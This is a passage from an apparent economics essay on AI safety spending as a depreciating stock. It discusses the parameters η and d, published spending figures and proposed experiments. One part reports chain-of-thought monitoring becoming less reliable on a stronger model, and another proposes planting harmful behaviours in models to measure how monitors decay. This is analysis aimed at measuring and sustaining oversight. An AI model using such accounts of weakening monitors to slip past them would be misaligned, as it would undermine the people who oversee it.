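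Jones also asked what the money would buy. The costs of protection were well defined in the pandemic, but he finds it less clear what an investment against AI risk would be. Most of the measures that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2024 would also affect how fast AI develops, so it is hard to separate safety spending from slower development. For scale, he put American spending on climate mitigation at about 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP and AI investment at about 1 percent. His minimum budget for AI safety would therefore be about as large as all AI investment at the time.

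Lashkari also sketched a version with many periods, in which today's safety spending and pace of AI development help determine the conditions at the start of the next period. He was thinking of people learning about the danger over time. A stock of safety knowledge could enter the same equation as one of those conditions, and the safety budget would then depend on how fast that stock depreciates.

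### Does AI safety knowledge outlast a generation of models?

In AI, the stock of safety depreciates more because the systems change than because people forget. A safety method can remain well known and still protect less, because it works less well on a stronger model.

One recent case points that way. Many AI models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and a person or another program can read it for signs that the model is about to do something harmful. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that this monitoring had become less reliable with its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, so the skill of reading a chain of thought had become less useful even though nobody had forgotten it.

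There is also a strong case that safety spending is a stock. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems on human judgements. People compared pairs of short clips, and the system learned to produce the kind of behaviour they preferred. The researchers tested the method on simulated robots and Atari games. Five years later OpenAI used the same approach to train its language model GPT-3 to follow instructions, and it became a standard part of training chatbots. The method remained useful when applied to language instead of video games, and through several later generations of models.

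Training on human judgements may make safety work look more durable than it usually is. It made chatbots more useful as well as better behaved, so companies had a commercial reason to keep adapting it. They might have let a method without that benefit lapse. The training also depends on people being able to tell good output from bad, which gets harder as models take on work that few people can check. So the method could last for a decade and then weaken fairly suddenly.

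Two cases are too few to give a rate, but they suggest that d differs a lot between methods and that a single number, such as Cook and Corlouer's 3 percent a year, leaves out most of what matters. It also seems natural to count the loss per generation of models rather than per year. If a method loses 20 percent of its remaining protection with each new generation, d is 20 percent with one generation a year, 36 percent with two, and 49 percent with three. If safety knowledge wears out this way, developers who slow down make their existing knowledge last longer, even if they do no extra research.

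Adapting an old method to a new model usually costs less than inventing one, which further blurs the distinction between a flow and a stock. A laboratory may keep a method working for years by spending a little on each generation of models. That spending would be a yearly expense that never ends, like paying guards, but it would maintain a stock.

### How much does anyone spend?

The only well-known total for spending on existential risk, Ord's $100 million a year as of 2020, is old and equals roughly a millionth of world output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that it also leaves out regulation. Regulation is mostly a flow, while explicit spending on existential risk goes largely to research, which adds to the stock. Relying on Ord's figure alone therefore probably overstates the share of the world's total effort that goes into the stock.

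For AI, the published figures are mostly promises and proposals. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* cites two of them. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a safety team it later dissolved. The pledge did not cover later purchases, so even if OpenAI had kept it, the pledged share of its total computing power would have shrunk as the company bought more. Bengio and colleagues asked for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The paper's own safety share of 5 percent is a scenario assumption.

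Philanthropic totals are just as hard to use. The OpenAI Foundation has promised to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. The commentary *AI 161 Part 2 Every Debate on AI* objects that this is less than 1 percent of the foundation's assets and that most of the money will go to causes unrelated to the risks of advanced AI. The full billion therefore doesn't belong in a total for existential safety, though part of it may.

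Company accounts don't settle the matter either. According to the same paper on frontier compute, at least 73 percent of the computing costs in one leading laboratory's 2026 accounts went to something other than serving paying customers. That figure combines safety research with research that makes models stronger. An outside observer can detect and count computing power, and a cloud provider can see whether a customer is training a model or running one. Telling safety research from capability research is harder, and genuine safety research can make models more capable, as training on human judgements did. A laboratory's safety total therefore depends largely on how it labels its projects.

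### Why a spending total cannot reveal η or d

Even a perfect yearly total of safety spending would leave both parameters of the stock model unknown. Economists can't estimate the protection exponent η without observing the hazard, which nobody can do. Eighty years without an existential catastrophe is 92 percent likely if the hazard is 0.1 percent a year and 96 percent likely if it is half that, so the record since 1945 is hardly any help in distinguishing the two rates.

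Even if someone knew the hazard, they might not be able to tell whether safety work reduces it. In the comparison model, the hazard's growth rate equals ε times the growth rate of consumption, minus η times the growth rate of the safety stock. If consumption grows by 2 percent a year, the stock by 4 percent and the hazard by 2 percent, the data fit ε = 1 with η = 0, which means that safety work is useless, and fit ε = 3 with η = 1 equally well. Spending and danger have both risen for decades, and when everything rises smoothly, the effect of consumption can't be separated from the effect of safety work.

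Expert judgement about a large increase in spending gives a rough estimate of η. Shulman and Thornley estimate that an extra $400 billion over a decade would cut that decade's risk by at least about 5 percent. If the world already spends $100 million a year, as Ord thought, the extra money would raise the decade's budget about 400-fold, and an η of only 0.009 would produce that cut. If the relevant spending is already $10 billion a year, the budget would rise fivefold, and η would be about 0.035. The estimated cut is a lower bound, and η may not be constant over such a large change in spending. Still, both values are far below the 0.3 in Aschenbrenner's simulation and the 1 used in the comparison model, and they differ by a factor of almost four only because current spending is uncertain.

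Jones's work has the same weakness, because all of his numbers follow from values he assumed. The corresponding number ranges from about 0.06 to 0.70 across his scenarios and is 0.01 in his rough calculation.

Smooth growth doesn't reveal the depreciation rate either, since in the comparison model a steadily rising budget fits every value of d. A sudden loss of funding is much more informative. After five years without any funding, a programme keeps 77 percent of its protection if d is 5 percent, 59 percent if d is 10 percent, and 3 percent if d is 50 percent. Researchers could look for programmes that governments closed abruptly and measure how well their staff, equipment or procedures perform some years later. Pathogen laboratories and disease surveillance would offer more such cases than nuclear weapons, where the records are secret.

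A cheaper experiment is possible for AI. A laboratory could apply the same safety method, unchanged, to every new model it trains. It would plant a known set of harmful behaviours in each model and record how many the method catches. Because the method stays fixed, any decline in that number would measure obsolescence alone. The laboratory could also give a second team a set budget for updating the method, which would show how much it costs to maintain the protection.

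Suppose a monitor catches 90 percent of harmful actions in one model and 80 percent in the next. The catch rate has fallen by only a ninth, but the share of harmful actions it misses has doubled. If danger is proportional to that share, the monitor has lost about 30 percent of its protection, measured on the logarithmic scale S used in the leap test. A laboratory that judged the loss by the drop in catch rate would badly underestimate d.

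Estimating η would also require variation in effort. If several laboratories gave the same research problem to teams of very different sizes, chosen at random, the differences in results would show how much protection extra spending buys, at least for harms small enough to be counted. Researchers would still have to judge whether the same exponent holds for a catastrophe that has never happened, because the planted behaviours are ones they can already imagine.
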